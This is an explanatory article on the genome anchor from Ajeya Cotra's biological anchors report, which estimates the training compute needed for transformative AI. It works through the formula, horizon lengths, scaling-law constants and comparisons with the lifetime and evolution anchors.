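# The genome anchor: a genome-sized model as an estimate of the computation needed for transformative AI

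## Background: estimating AI training needs from biology

The genome anchor is one of six estimates of how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, meaning one that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) derives each estimate by using biological quantities as reference points, or anchors, for quantities in computing. The genome anchor uses the work a human brain does each second and the number of bytes in the human genome. The result is about 3e33 arithmetic operations (a 3 followed by 33 zeros), which is far more than one human brain performs in a lifetime but far fewer than all nervous systems have performed in the history of animals.

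### What the 2020 report set out to estimate

Forecasts of AI based on the brain go back at least to the 1990s. Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others estimated how fast the brain computes, projected the falling price of computing forward, and expected human-level AI roughly when a machine as powerful as a brain would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. In the podcast interview *Forecasting transformative AI* (Filan 2021), Cotra said that these forecasts underestimated the computation needed to find the program such a machine would run. Finding the program may take vastly more computation than running it.

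She split the problem into two questions. How much computation would it take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, given a few years of effort by researchers? And in what year could some project afford that much? She used the biological anchors only for the first question. For the second, she extended existing trends. According to a 2022 summary of the report by the research organisation Epoch AI, she assumed that the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending on a single training run grows to at most 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

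Open Philanthropy wanted to know when transformative AI might arrive because the timing affected which projects it should fund. If there was at least a 10% chance of it arriving by 2036, it made sense to fund work aimed at institutions and techniques that were already known. Slower and broader projects, such as work with high-school students, looked better by comparison if the technology was certain to be more than 30 years away.

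To be concrete, Cotra estimated what it would take to train a single model that would make the economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25 if copies of it were used everywhere. She did not think this was the only route to such growth, or even the most likely one. Scott Alexander points out in his review, *Biological Anchors*, that she thought many interacting systems might well cause this growth before anyone trained one such model. She saw reasons why the figure for a single training run could be too high or too low, and used it as a central estimate.

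### Units, and the speed of a brain

A study for Open Philanthropy defines one FLOP, or floating point operation, as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers held in a computer's version of scientific notation. Working out 2.5 × 4.1 takes one FLOP. FLOP measures the total work in a computation, while FLOP per second measures speed. Training AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP and was the largest training run of 2019. A run of 1e24 FLOP would be ten times as large, or one order of magnitude larger, and a run of 1e26 FLOP would be three orders of magnitude larger.

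A parameter is an adjustable number inside a model. A formula that predicts the rent of a flat as a fixed sum plus so much per square metre has two parameters. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has about 1.5 billion. Training is the process of setting the parameters. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a network that receives a million photographs labelled "dog" or "cat" and changes its internal wiring a little after each one to do better on similar pictures.

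Computers can run faster or slower than people, so Cotra also measures experience in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words, which may be a thousandth of a real second.

All six estimates use the brain's computing speed. Cotra took about 1e15 FLOP per second as her central value, from a study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The reasoning is that a human brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses (the connections between neurons), each synapse fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. There are about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so computation inside neurons adds little unless each neuron does about a thousand times as much as each synapse. The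 value is uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, note that the estimates in Carlsmith's study range from 1e12 to 7e21.

Cotra assumed the transformative model would run at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the brain's rate. She subtracted one order of magnitude because the model would not need to do everything a person can, and added two because engineered things tend to be less efficient than evolved ones.

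### The six anchors

The estimates also differ in how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. Cotra calls this the effective horizon length, and each stretch of experience of that length yields one data point. A language model gets feedback as soon as it predicts the next word, while a program that plays a ten-minute game of StarCraft may get none until the game ends. For an animal under natural selection, one data point is a whole life, and the feedback is whether the animal reproduced. Each data point takes more computation when the horizon is longer, because the model has to run for the whole horizon.

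From the cheapest to the most expensive, with the median estimate for each:

- The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and about age 32 (1e28 FLOP).
- The short-horizon neural network anchor is a model with the brain-based speed and the number of parameters usual for a network of that speed, trained on feedback that arrives within about 17 minutes (1e31 FLOP).
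- The genome anchor keeps the brain-based speed but allows the model only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback that takes a year or more (3e33 FLOP).
- The medium-horizon neural network anchor has the usual number of parameters and feedback that takes between 17 minutes and 12 days (3e34 FLOP).
- The long-horizon neural network anchor has the same kind of network again, with feedback that can take years (1e38 FLOP).
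- The evolution anchor starts from the computation that all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons (1e41 FLOP).

The first and last estimates on the list derive the total training computation directly from biology, without assuming a model size.

### One lifetime

A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity. At 1e15 FLOP per second, the brain performs 1e15 × 1e9 = 1e24 FLOP in that time. This is only ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar, which cost around a million dollars to train.

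Cotra doubted that so little computation would be enough. Models in 2020 already needed far more experience than people. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a human reader about a hundred lifetimes, and AlphaStar trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also start with advantages that a new network lacks, such as a readiness to recognise faces or to expect objects to have edges. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found them one to three orders of magnitude worse on the energy needed to run them, but three to five worse on manufacturing cost. A lifetime of learning seemed to Cotra more like manufacture than like operation. She "somewhat arbitrarily" raised the estimate by three orders of magnitude, to 1e27.

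The last step, to 1e28, accounts for the absence of transformative AI by 2020. If 1e23 FLOP were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already. Cotra therefore set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 to zero, reduced the probability of values between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller reductions for higher values, and left values above 1e27 alone. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raised the median of the rest. Later experience supports her distrust of the unadjusted figure. Training Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5e24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. On these numbers, that is more than a brain performs by age 32, yet PaLM was not transformative.

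### The whole of evolution

To estimate the computation done by evolution, Cotra multiplied a length of time by a rate of computation. She counted from around 600 million years ago, when the ancestors of animals split from other life with complex cells, because nearly all animals have neurons. That is roughly 1e16 seconds.

The rate depends on which animals did most of the computing. Between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes, a group of very small worms, are alive at any one time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so Cotra assumed that each worm performs 1e4 FLOP per second, or 1e25 FLOP per second for 1e21 worms. Seven billion humans at 1e15 FLOP per second each would perform nearly as much, 7e24, but humans were rare or absent for almost all of the period, while tiny animals have probably always been plentiful. She concluded that the average ancestor was more like a nematode than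 a mammal, and used 1e25 FLOP per second as the average over the period. Multiplying this by 1e16 seconds gives a total of 1e41 FLOP.

Cotra did not adjust this figure, although she thought natural selection a wasteful way to search. A population grows as large as its surroundings can support, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and luck has a large effect on which animals breed. She weighed these possible savings against computation the estimate might have missed, such as that done by cells that worked somewhat like neurons before neurons existed. So 1e41 FLOP works better as a ceiling than as a best guess. GPT-4's training is further evidence for this. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate that it took 2.1e25 FLOP, which corresponds to about two seconds of evolution at Cotra's rate. Natural selection among worms would have achieved nothing in two seconds, so machine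 learning evidently gets much more out of each operation.

### Objections to the evolution figure

The 1e41 FLOP estimate covers only nervous systems. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that rerunning evolution would also require computing the animals' surroundings. How much this adds depends on how detailed the surroundings have to be. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated that a billion years of a Minecraft-like world would take 5e27 FLOP, and a billion years of present-day atmospheric simulation 4e29. Both are negligible compared with 1e41. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by the blogger Meandering Moose, assumed that the simulation must follow every atom and arrived at 1e60.

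The simulated environment probably wouldn't need to model individual atoms. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, think that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably produce intelligence with less computation than a copy of nature. Even if simulating the environment took as much computation as simulating all the nervous systems together, the total would only double. That would allow about 2e10 FLOP per second for every square metre of the Earth's surface.

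Most of the spread in these estimates comes from how finely one models a neuron, and hardly any from whether one counts worms or insects. Moving the number of nematodes to either end of its range shifts the total by one order of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom instead counted 1e19 insects, each with the 1e5 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to include all other animals, which gives 1e25 neurons. At one FLOP per second per neuron, the lowest figure they consider, the total rate is exactly Cotra's. A simple model of a single neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP per second, which adds three orders of magnitude, and the most detailed models add about ten. They state their result as 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP per second, sustained for a year, but while their inputs reproduce the upper end, they put the lower end nearer 1e34.

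In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil used physics to bound evolution's total computation. He started from the energy the Earth gives off and the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, made large deductions for the inefficiency of real brains and for energy that never reaches a living thing, and arrived at about 1e45 FLOP as a safe upper bound. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the actual efficiency of a human body or brain and obtained upper bounds of 2e40 and 6e40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate. Their bounds, published in an unpolished draft, are hard to reproduce from the method they describe. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP per second on 20 watts performs 5e13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, the roughly 4e33 joules the Earth receives in a billion years would be enough for 2e47 FLOP, so the energy argument gives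 no strong reason to lower Cotra's estimate.

Erdil also raises a deeper worry, that people could only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. If it does so on only one planet in a billion, a second run of the same size would almost certainly fail, and 1e41 would be much too low. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil thinks the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude and may be zero. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that if the history of life included several very improbable steps, they should be spread out over hundreds of millions of years. The abilities that set humans apart from other apes arose within about the last ten million years, which looks too quick for a step of that kind.

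The estimate could be too high by at least as much as it could be too low. Much of natural selection went into things like the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. An engineer could skip all this. Shulman and Bostrom say that doing so might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they know of no good way to tell which.

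### The outer loop and the inner loop

The lifetime and evolution figures describe parts of a single process in which learning happens on two levels. In the outer loop, natural selection searches over genomes and keeps those whose carriers leave descendants. In the inner loop, each genome builds a nervous system, which learns from experience for one lifetime. In AI, the outer loop corresponds to training, or to researchers' trial and error with designs, and the inner loop corresponds to what one design learns in a single life or run.

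Almost all the computation takes place in the inner loop. Copying a genome with a few mutations takes very little computation, but the only way to test the new genome is for an animal to live with it. Shulman and Bostrom likewise note that testing the candidates typically takes the most computation in artificial evolution. The lifetime anchor includes one inner loop, a human one, while the evolution anchor includes every inner loop that ever ran, most of them in animals with very few neurons.

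Both figures depend on an extreme assumption about the outer loop. One human lifetime of computation is the right amount only if researchers can get the product of the outer loop without spending any computation on it. They would have to be able to write down the algorithm by which a baby develops and learns, as Cotra put it to Filan. Nobody could do that in 2020. The total computation of evolution is the right amount only if researchers have to repeat the whole search and have no better method than mutation and survival. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, is a better method because it calculates which direction to change each parameter to improve the result, whereas mutations occur regardless of whether they help.

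The computation needed for training probably lies between 1e28 and 1e41, a range of thirteen orders of magnitude. According to the summary in *Bio Anchors*, even Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who rejects this style of forecasting, placed the proper comparison for training between evolution and a human childhood, and expected new methods to move AI towards the childhood end. An estimate in that range has to include some computation for finding a good learner, but assume a more efficient search than evolution's. The neural network anchors base that amount on the number of parameters in a brain-sized network. The genome gives a much smaller number, because whatever information natural selection accumulated about building a brain that learns had to fit in about 750 million bytes.

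## The hypothesis and how its number is calculated

For the genome anchor, Cotra assumes that a transformative model has roughly the speed of a human brain and about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. She calculates how much data such a model needs by applying the relationship between parameters and data in existing neural networks to that parameter count.

The hypothesis is based on evolution, which searched among short genomes rather than all possible settings of a brain's synapses. If researchers could search in the same way, training would have to set fewer than a billion parameters instead of hundreds of trillions, and would need far less data.

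### Four claims

The estimate depends on four claims, and any one of them could be wrong while the others hold.

- The model runs at about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, as in the neural network anchors, so nothing about the genome enters here.
- It has about 7.5e8 parameters. Cotra used the number of bytes in the genome without adjusting it, and allowed three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. That gives a range from 750,000 parameters to 750 billion. She noted that a more careful version would ask how human designs compare with the genome, and how much of the genome concerns the brain.
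- Feedback on a change to the model takes between one and 32 subjective years. She expected a transformative model to need some ability that evolution selected for, such as learning from few examples, and that selection worked over whole generations.
- The need for data grows with the number of parameters as it does in ordinary networks.

The last claim is bold, because no ordinary network resembles a genome-sized model. Such a model would have 7.5e8 parameters and perform 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, or about 13 million FLOP per parameter. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, and a few inputs per second are enough to keep up with human speech or reading.

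### The formula

Cotra uses one formula for the genome anchor and the three neural network anchors:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's speed in FLOP per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds per data point, so F times H is the computation per data point. P is the number of parameters, and the constants K and α convert it into a number of data points. Multiplying the computation per data point by the number of data points gives a total in FLOP.

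A simple case shows why the number of data points needed should depend on the number of parameters. The formula for a flat's rent has two parameters, a fixed sum and a price per metre. One flat is not enough to determine them, because many combinations of the two would give its rent exactly. Two flats of different sizes are enough if rents follow the formula perfectly, but real rents vary for other reasons too, so in practice it takes more. Each parameter adds an unknown, and each data point gives only limited information about the unknowns.

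For neural networks the evidence is mostly experimental. Researchers train many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and measure the loss, a score of how badly each one predicts. They then fit a curve, often of this form:

loss = E + A / P^a + B / D^b

Here D is the number of data points, and the other letters are fitted constants. Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term and adding data only the last, so enlarging the network without adding data soon gains almost nothing. In an ordinary network, each data point takes computation in proportion to P, so the total is proportional to P × D. Reaching a given loss with the least computation then requires D to grow as P^(a/b). The exponent α in the training formula corresponds to this ratio. Ten times the parameters need ten times the data at α = 1, and 6.3 times the data at α = 0.8, the value Cotra used as her central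 estimate.

The formula has no separate terms for running the training environment or calculating the gradients. Running the environment takes almost no computation for text, but in a video game it can take about as much as running the model. Calculating the gradients in ordinary training takes about twice as much computation as running the model. Each might increase the total by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the uncertainties in the other terms.

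### Why the horizon is years long

The effective horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to a model helped. Epoch AI suggests that for a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, the horizon might be only the length of the sentence. Cotra argued that a transformative model might need a horizon of years.

She argued that a single transformative model would have to take over a wide range of jobs or speed up research enormously. Both involve learning things that were not in the training data, so the model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Standard training methods are far less efficient. OpenAI's system for the game Dota played for 7,000 subjective years, while professional players practise for a few. These methods had been in use for decades without a dramatic improvement in how much they learn from each example,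 and she doubted that anyone would soon write a better one by hand. She thought the more likely route was meta-learning, which means using a crude method to train a model that then learns new things by a better method of its own.

The last step is to estimate how long it takes to recognise a better learner. Dogs take months to learn to guide the blind or herd sheep, so a few minutes of observation will not show which of two models is slightly better at learning skills of that kind. The same limit applied to evolution, and the animals selected for learning ability probably had generations of several months or years. Cotra treated the length of a generation as a naive default for the horizon, but thought the true value could be much lower.

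In her sketch of such a training run, a population of agents lives in a rich simulated world. They compete and cooperate over episodes that last several subjective years, and training favours those that collect the most reward. In another version, a model spends a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before a person judges the result. Either way, the developer would have to run the model much faster than real time, so that those years pass in hours.

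The word "effective" matters because most tasks mix fast and slow feedback. A game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system reached a high standard with a horizon of about two minutes because it was so strong in quick fights that mediocre strategy was enough. Cotra gives an artificial example of an agent learning to walk left in a complicated body. It gets feedback on its control of the body at every step, but feedback on its direction only after 10,000 steps. Walking is much harder to learn than which direction to go. If 999 of every 1,000 data points concern walking, the average horizon is only about 11 steps.

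That average is very sensitive to the mixture. She also considered a range of timescales from one second to 32 years, each ten times as long as the one before. A fixed share of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if that share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%.

Developers can also shorten a horizon deliberately. Human overseers could reward a model for steps that tend to lead to good outcomes, much as adults approve of a child's homework years before it pays off. Developers can also break a long decision into short pieces of reasoning that a model learns separately. Cotra thought these methods were more likely to reduce horizons to a few subjective minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, because they would need a lot of infrastructure and practice.

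The genome anchor has no short-horizon or medium-horizon version. Epoch AI explains that the anchor's training has the same structure as evolution, where feedback is sparse, so the estimate makes sense only with long horizons.

The formula also makes total computation proportional to H. This is clearly right in a simple case. If someone inserted a blank frame after every frame of a video game, a model would have to process twice as many frames to get the same feedback. In real tasks, which are less simple, the effect comes mainly from noise, according to *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, because estimates of which way to change each parameter vary more over a longer horizon, and averaging out that variation takes proportionally more samples.

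*The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* describes experiments on this with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The experiments used Dota 2, a set of simpler games called Procgen, and a toy task based on images of handwritten digits, in which the researchers could change the horizon directly. Computation still grew as a power of model size, with an exponent similar to that for language models, but the multiplier varied a lot between environments. This supports the general shape of the formula but gives little help in choosing H for tasks that last years, since no experiment has come close to that length.

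### Working out the number

Cotra spread the horizon evenly on a logarithmic scale between 3e7 subjective seconds (about one year) and 1e9 (about 32 years). The midpoint on that scale is 1.73e8 seconds, or about five and a half years. One data point therefore takes 1e16 × 1.73e8 = 1.73e24 FLOP, which is more than two-thirds of the computation used to train PaLM.

The simplest assumption about data is one data point per parameter, which she used herself in a related calculation about mice. Then:

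1e16 × 1.73e8 × 7.5e8 = 1.3e33 FLOP

That amounts to about four billion subjective years of experience. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a price she called optimistic for 2020, the computation would cost $13 quadrillion, well over a hundred times what the world economy produces in a year.

Her general rule for data gives a higher figure. In an example about learning video games, she set K to 1,700 and α to 0.8. (The printed line has 1e11, the speed of the model in the example, where the parameter count belongs. Her stated answer of 2e25 FLOP comes out only with the example's 3e9 parameters.) For a genome-sized model, 7.5e8^0.8 is 1.26e7, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 2.1e10 data points, or about 29 for each parameter. The total is:

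1e16 × 1.73e8 × 2.1e10 = 3.7e34 FLOP

Cotra states a median of about 3e33 for the genome anchor, but her printed constants give a figure twelve times as high. With the other inputs unchanged, K would have to be about 140, or α about 0.68, to give 3e33. The medians of the inputs need not multiply to exactly the median of the result, but they should come close if the inputs are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, as most of these are.

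The stated figure probably comes from a smaller K. According to *Biological Anchors*, a model with 1e15 parameters would take H × 1e30 FLOP to train. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, that implies 1e14 data points and therefore a K of 100. The same K gives 2.2e33 FLOP for the genome anchor, close to the stated median. The table applies both values of K to all four estimates that use the formula, with 3e14 parameters for the neural network anchors.

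| Estimate | Middle horizon | FLOP with K = 100 | FLOP with K = 1,700 | Cotra's stated median | Epoch AI's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon network | 32 seconds | 1.2e31 | 2.1e32 | 1e31 | 1e32 |
| Medium-horizon network | 8.8 hours | 1.2e34 | 2.1e35 | 3e34 | 3e34 |
| Long-horizon network | 1 year | 1.2e37 | 2.1e38 | 1e38 | 1e37 |
| Genome anchor | 5.5 years | 2.2e33 | 3.7e34 | 3e33 | 1e33 |

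No single value of K fits all four stated medians. A K of 100 comes within a factor of three of every median except the long-horizon one, which 1,700 fits better. Anyone using the genome anchor should treat it as a range from 1e33 to 4e34, even if its inputs are right.

### Which input matters most

Multiplying each input by ten shows how strongly the result depends on it. The last column shows the effect of moving from the central value to either end of the range Cotra allowed. For K, it shows the effect of moving from 100 to 1,700.

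| Input | Central value | Ten times the input multiplies the result by | Effect of the input's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, speed | 1e16 | 10 | 1,000 or more |
| H, horizon | 1.73e8 seconds | 10 | about 6 |
| K, data multiplier | 100 to 1,700 | 10 | 17 |
| P, parameters | 7.5e8 | 6.3 | about 250 |

Speed matters most, because the estimate is directly proportional to it and it is the least certain of the four inputs. Cotra allowed three orders of magnitude either way for the model's size relative to a brain, on top of the disagreement about how fast a brain computes. An error in the parameter count, which gives the genome anchor its name, changes the estimate less than a proportionally equal error in any other input. If the right count were 7.5e7 or 7.5e9, the estimate would fall to about 5e32 or rise to about 2e34.

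The small range for H could be misleading. It covers only lives of one to 32 years because the hypothesis assumes the horizon is that long. If an effective horizon of nine hours were enough, the total would fall by a factor of more than 5,000.

The exponent α needs separate treatment because multiplying it by ten would be absurd. If K stays fixed, raising α from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies the result by nearly eight. But K and α have to be chosen together to match the amount of data that existing networks need, and many of those networks are about this size. GPT-2, for example, has only twice as many parameters as the genome has bytes. If we know how much data GPT-2 needs, scaling down to 7.5e8 parameters means dividing that amount by 1.7 if α is 0.8, or by 2 if α is 1.

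This is an advantage of the genome anchor over the neural network anchors. In the comments on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a reader thought its evidence allowed any exponent from about 0.3 to 1.6, although its author thought 1 was more likely than not. If the data requirement is fixed at GPT-2's size, that range changes the estimate for a genome-sized model by less than a factor of two in either direction. For a network with 3e14 parameters, the same range could divide the estimate by over 400 or multiply it by 17,000. Cotra's distribution for the genome anchor is narrower than those for the neural network anchors. She says this is mainly because she treated the number of bytes in the genome as a single known value, but also because a genome-sized model is close to existing models in parameter count.

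### The same training with an ordinary network

The genome anchor most closely resembles the long-horizon neural network anchor, which has the same speed and the same reason for expecting slow feedback, but far more parameters.

For the neural network anchors, Cotra calculated the parameter count from the number of FLOP the model runs per second. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter on each forward pass, which is one run from input to output. She estimated that a transformative model would need 0.1 to 10 passes per second, based on how fast people speak (about 2.5 words per second), how quickly they react to events (in about a quarter of a second), and how often each synapse in the brain fires (between once in ten seconds and twice a second). Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 1e16 FLOP per second would have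 between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters.

She expected researchers to aim for the low end, because models with fewer parameters need less data, and settled on about one parameter for every 30 FLOP per second. The result is 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and 400,000 times the number of bytes in the genome.

At α = 0.8, the long-horizon network, which has 400,000 times as many parameters as the genome anchor, needs about 30,000 times as many data points. But the genome anchor's data points are longer, with a middle horizon of five and a half years. The long-horizon network's middle horizon is one year, because its range includes horizons as short as 12 days. This difference reduces the saving by a factor of 5.5, so by the formula the genome anchor should need about 5,500 times less computation. The stated medians, 3e33 for the genome anchor and 1e38 for the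 long-horizon network, differ by a factor of about 33,000, and the rounded figures from Epoch AI differ by a factor of 10,000. By any of these figures, the smaller parameter count reduces the computation needed by about four orders of magnitude.

Whether anyone could achieve that saving is a separate question. Cotra thought the hypothesis could be read either as a prediction that researchers will design a compact model of this kind or as a limit on how much an ordinary network has to learn from slow feedback. The calculation is the same under both readings.

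### How the data rule has changed since 2020

In March 2022, DeepMind researchers published results that changed the accepted relationship between parameters and data. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same computation as their earlier model Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, did better on a wide range of tests than both Gopher and GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Their rule was that data should double whenever parameters double, so α should be 1. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, later found errors in one of the DeepMind team's estimation methods, but their corrected version agreed with the team's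 other methods.

In a discussion of nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jacob Hilton worked out what the new exponent meant for the biological anchors. If a transformative model has 100,000 times as many parameters as current ones, it needs ten times as much computation as an exponent of 0.8 would suggest. That applies to the neural network anchors. For a genome-sized model, which lies inside the range of sizes that DeepMind tested, the change in exponent makes little difference. What does matter is the number of data points per parameter. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. At that ratio the genome anchor becomes:

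1e16 × 1.73e8 × 20 × 7.5e8 = 2.6e34 FLOP

This is about nine times the stated median, but slightly less than the 3.7e34 that the printed constants already gave. At the same ratio, the figure for the long-horizon network would rise from 1e38 to about 2e39.

The Chinchilla result showed how to train models with less computation, yet it raises these estimates. nostalgebraist explains that the framework fixes the parameter count in advance, by comparison with the brain, so more data per parameter can only increase the computation required, even though the resulting model would be better. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that, in practice, the sensible response is to lower the number of parameters one expects to need. That can be done for a neural network anchor, whose parameter count was a guess about engineering. It is harder to justify for the genome anchor, since the Chinchilla result gives no reason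 to think the genome is any shorter. nostalgebraist also pointed out that the original distribution for data needs was broad and already gave substantial weight to exponents of 1 and above, which makes the result less important than it first looked.

A deeper problem is that the ratio of 20 comes from a trade-off the genome anchor lacks. The DeepMind team asked how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more data. They had to trade one against the other because each extra parameter increases the computation needed to process every data point. The genome anchor fixes the speed at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second however many parameters there are, so extra parameters don't increase the computation per data point, and the argument that D grows as P^(a/b) no longer holds. A genome-sized model might need one long episode per parameter or a thousand, and we can't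 tell which from experiments on ordinary language models.

Developers now often train a model on much more data than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, because a small model trained for longer costs less to run once it has millions of users. At 200 data points per parameter, the genome anchor would reach 2.6e35 FLOP. But developers use the extra data to reduce running costs after training, and Cotra was estimating the minimum computation needed to train a model. Developers have also begun to train on the same text several times as the supply of new text runs short. Repetition would save less in a long-horizon run, where most of the computation goes into running the model through years of experience, because a record of the model's earlier attempt doesn't show how it would behave after further training.

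## In what sense the estimate lies between a lifetime and evolution

The genome anchor's median of 3e33 FLOP is about three billion times the computation of one human lifetime, and the computation of all evolution is about thirty million times larger still. The estimate is therefore near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, but this means little by itself. A better reason to place it between a lifetime and evolution is that the training run it assumes would search over designs for a learner, as evolution did, but much more efficiently. Some critics doubt that AI developers would need such a search.

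### Halfway on a logarithmic scale

The genome anchor is roughly halfway between the lifetime and evolution figures only on a logarithmic scale, where every order of magnitude takes up the same space. On an ordinary scale, the midpoint between the lifetime figure of 1e24 and the evolution figure of 1e41 is 5e40, only a factor of two below the evolution figure. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is 10^32.5, or about 3e32, because 32.5 is halfway between 24 and 41. The genome anchor, at about 10^33.5, is one order of magnitude higher.

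With the lifetime anchor's adjusted median of 1e28, the midpoint rises to 10^34.5, or about 3e34, which puts the genome anchor one order of magnitude below it. The medium-horizon neural network anchor has a median of 3e34, about the same as the midpoint, but it isn't based on the genome. The short-horizon and long-horizon networks, at 1e31 and 1e38, also lie between a lifetime and evolution.

Cotra calculated the genome anchor by multiplying a speed, a horizon and an amount of data, not by averaging the lifetime and evolution figures. The result happened to fall near their midpoint. If nematodes had always been a hundred times as common as she assumed, the evolution figure would be 1e43 and the midpoint would rise tenfold, but the genome anchor would not change. A longer genome would raise the genome anchor without changing the lifetime or evolution figure.

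A different estimate of the brain's speed could also move the genome anchor away from the middle. If each synapse does a thousand times as much computation as Cotra assumed, the same is probably true of worms, and all three figures rise together. But if the extra computation happens only in large brains, the lifetime figure rises to 1e27 and the genome anchor to 3e36, while the evolution figure stays at 1e41. The midpoint would then be 1e34, two and a half orders of magnitude below the genome anchor.

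The estimates at both ends depend partly on judgement. Cotra left the evolution figure, the upper end, unadjusted partly because reducing it by several orders of magnitude would have put it below one of the middle estimates, the one for the long-horizon network. This seemed strange to her, because anyone who favours the evolution anchor expects training to work less well than gradient descent.

Checking that the estimate lies between the two ends can still catch gross errors. A total below 1e24 would mean that a computer could learn with less computation than a child's brain uses, and a total above 1e41 would mean that training works worse than natural selection. But the range spans 17 orders of magnitude, so even a poor estimate is likely to fall within it.

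### Counting simulated lives

Dividing each total by the computation needed to simulate one life is more informative. In the genome anchor, a life is one data point, which lasts about five and a half subjective years and takes 1.7e24 FLOP.

| Estimate | Total FLOP | Equivalent number of simulated lives |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor, raw | 1e24 | about 1 |
| Lifetime anchor, adjusted | 1e28 | 6,000 |
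| Genome anchor, stated median | 3e33 | 2 billion |
| Genome anchor, printed data rule | 3.7e34 | 21 billion |
| Long-horizon network | 1e38 | 6e13 |
| Evolution anchor | 1e41 | 6e16 |

The raw lifetime figure comes to about one life partly by coincidence. The simulated life is about a sixth as long as the lifetime anchor's 32 years, but it runs ten times as fast.

The genome anchor has the same two loops as evolution. In the inner loop, a model learns from experience over a life of several subjective years. In the outer loop, training adjusts the 7.5e8 parameters that determine how the model learns. The stated median allows about two lives for each parameter. Evolution's total computation would be enough for nearly 80 million such lives for each byte of the human genome. Almost all of the difference between the two estimates comes from replacing mutation and survival with a method that needs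 only a few lives per parameter.

Evolution's computation is equivalent to 6e16 lives of this kind, but most of its actual lives used far less. If the nematodes in Cotra's estimate lived for about a week each, then there have been roughly 2e31 of them, each using about 6e9 FLOP. One life in the genome anchor uses almost 300 trillion times as much. Evolution therefore ran an enormous number of small tests and had large brains to test only towards the end, whereas the genome anchor gives every candidate a brain's worth of computation from the start. Cotra mentions that a training run on the scale of evolution might use a model that grows as it trains, as animals' brains did. Her formula for the genome anchor doesn't account for this, although early lives in a growing model would take much less computation.

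### What the saving depends on

The genome anchor can save this much computation only under an assumption between the two extremes, that researchers can't write a good learner themselves but can set up a much more efficient search for one than natural selection.

Two billion lives are enough only if everything the search must find fits in a genome. The model must learn everything else from scratch in each life, as a child does.

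The search must also progress about as fast as ordinary training does, even though it gets much less feedback. If the only feedback were whether a life succeeded or failed, each life would supply at most one bit, and two billion lives at most two billion bits. The genome's 750 million bytes amount to six billion bits. For the stated median to hold, then, the feedback must be richer than success or failure, or many different settings must work. Either is possible, since the models in Cotra's sketch collect rewards throughout their lives, and a search for a good learner doesn't have to find one exact genome.

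Time is also a constraint if the parameters can be updated only at the end of each life. Suppose the model runs 10,000 times faster than real time, so that five and a half years take about five hours. The outer loop then gets about 1,800 rounds of updates in a year, and each round needs around a million copies of the model running in parallel. Cotra thinks natural selection probably had hundreds of millions of generations in which to improve animals' ability to learn. To finish in a year, each round of training would have to accomplish as much as at least 100,000 generations did. Gradient descent gets more out of each trial than mutation does, but nobody has measured how much more on a search like this.

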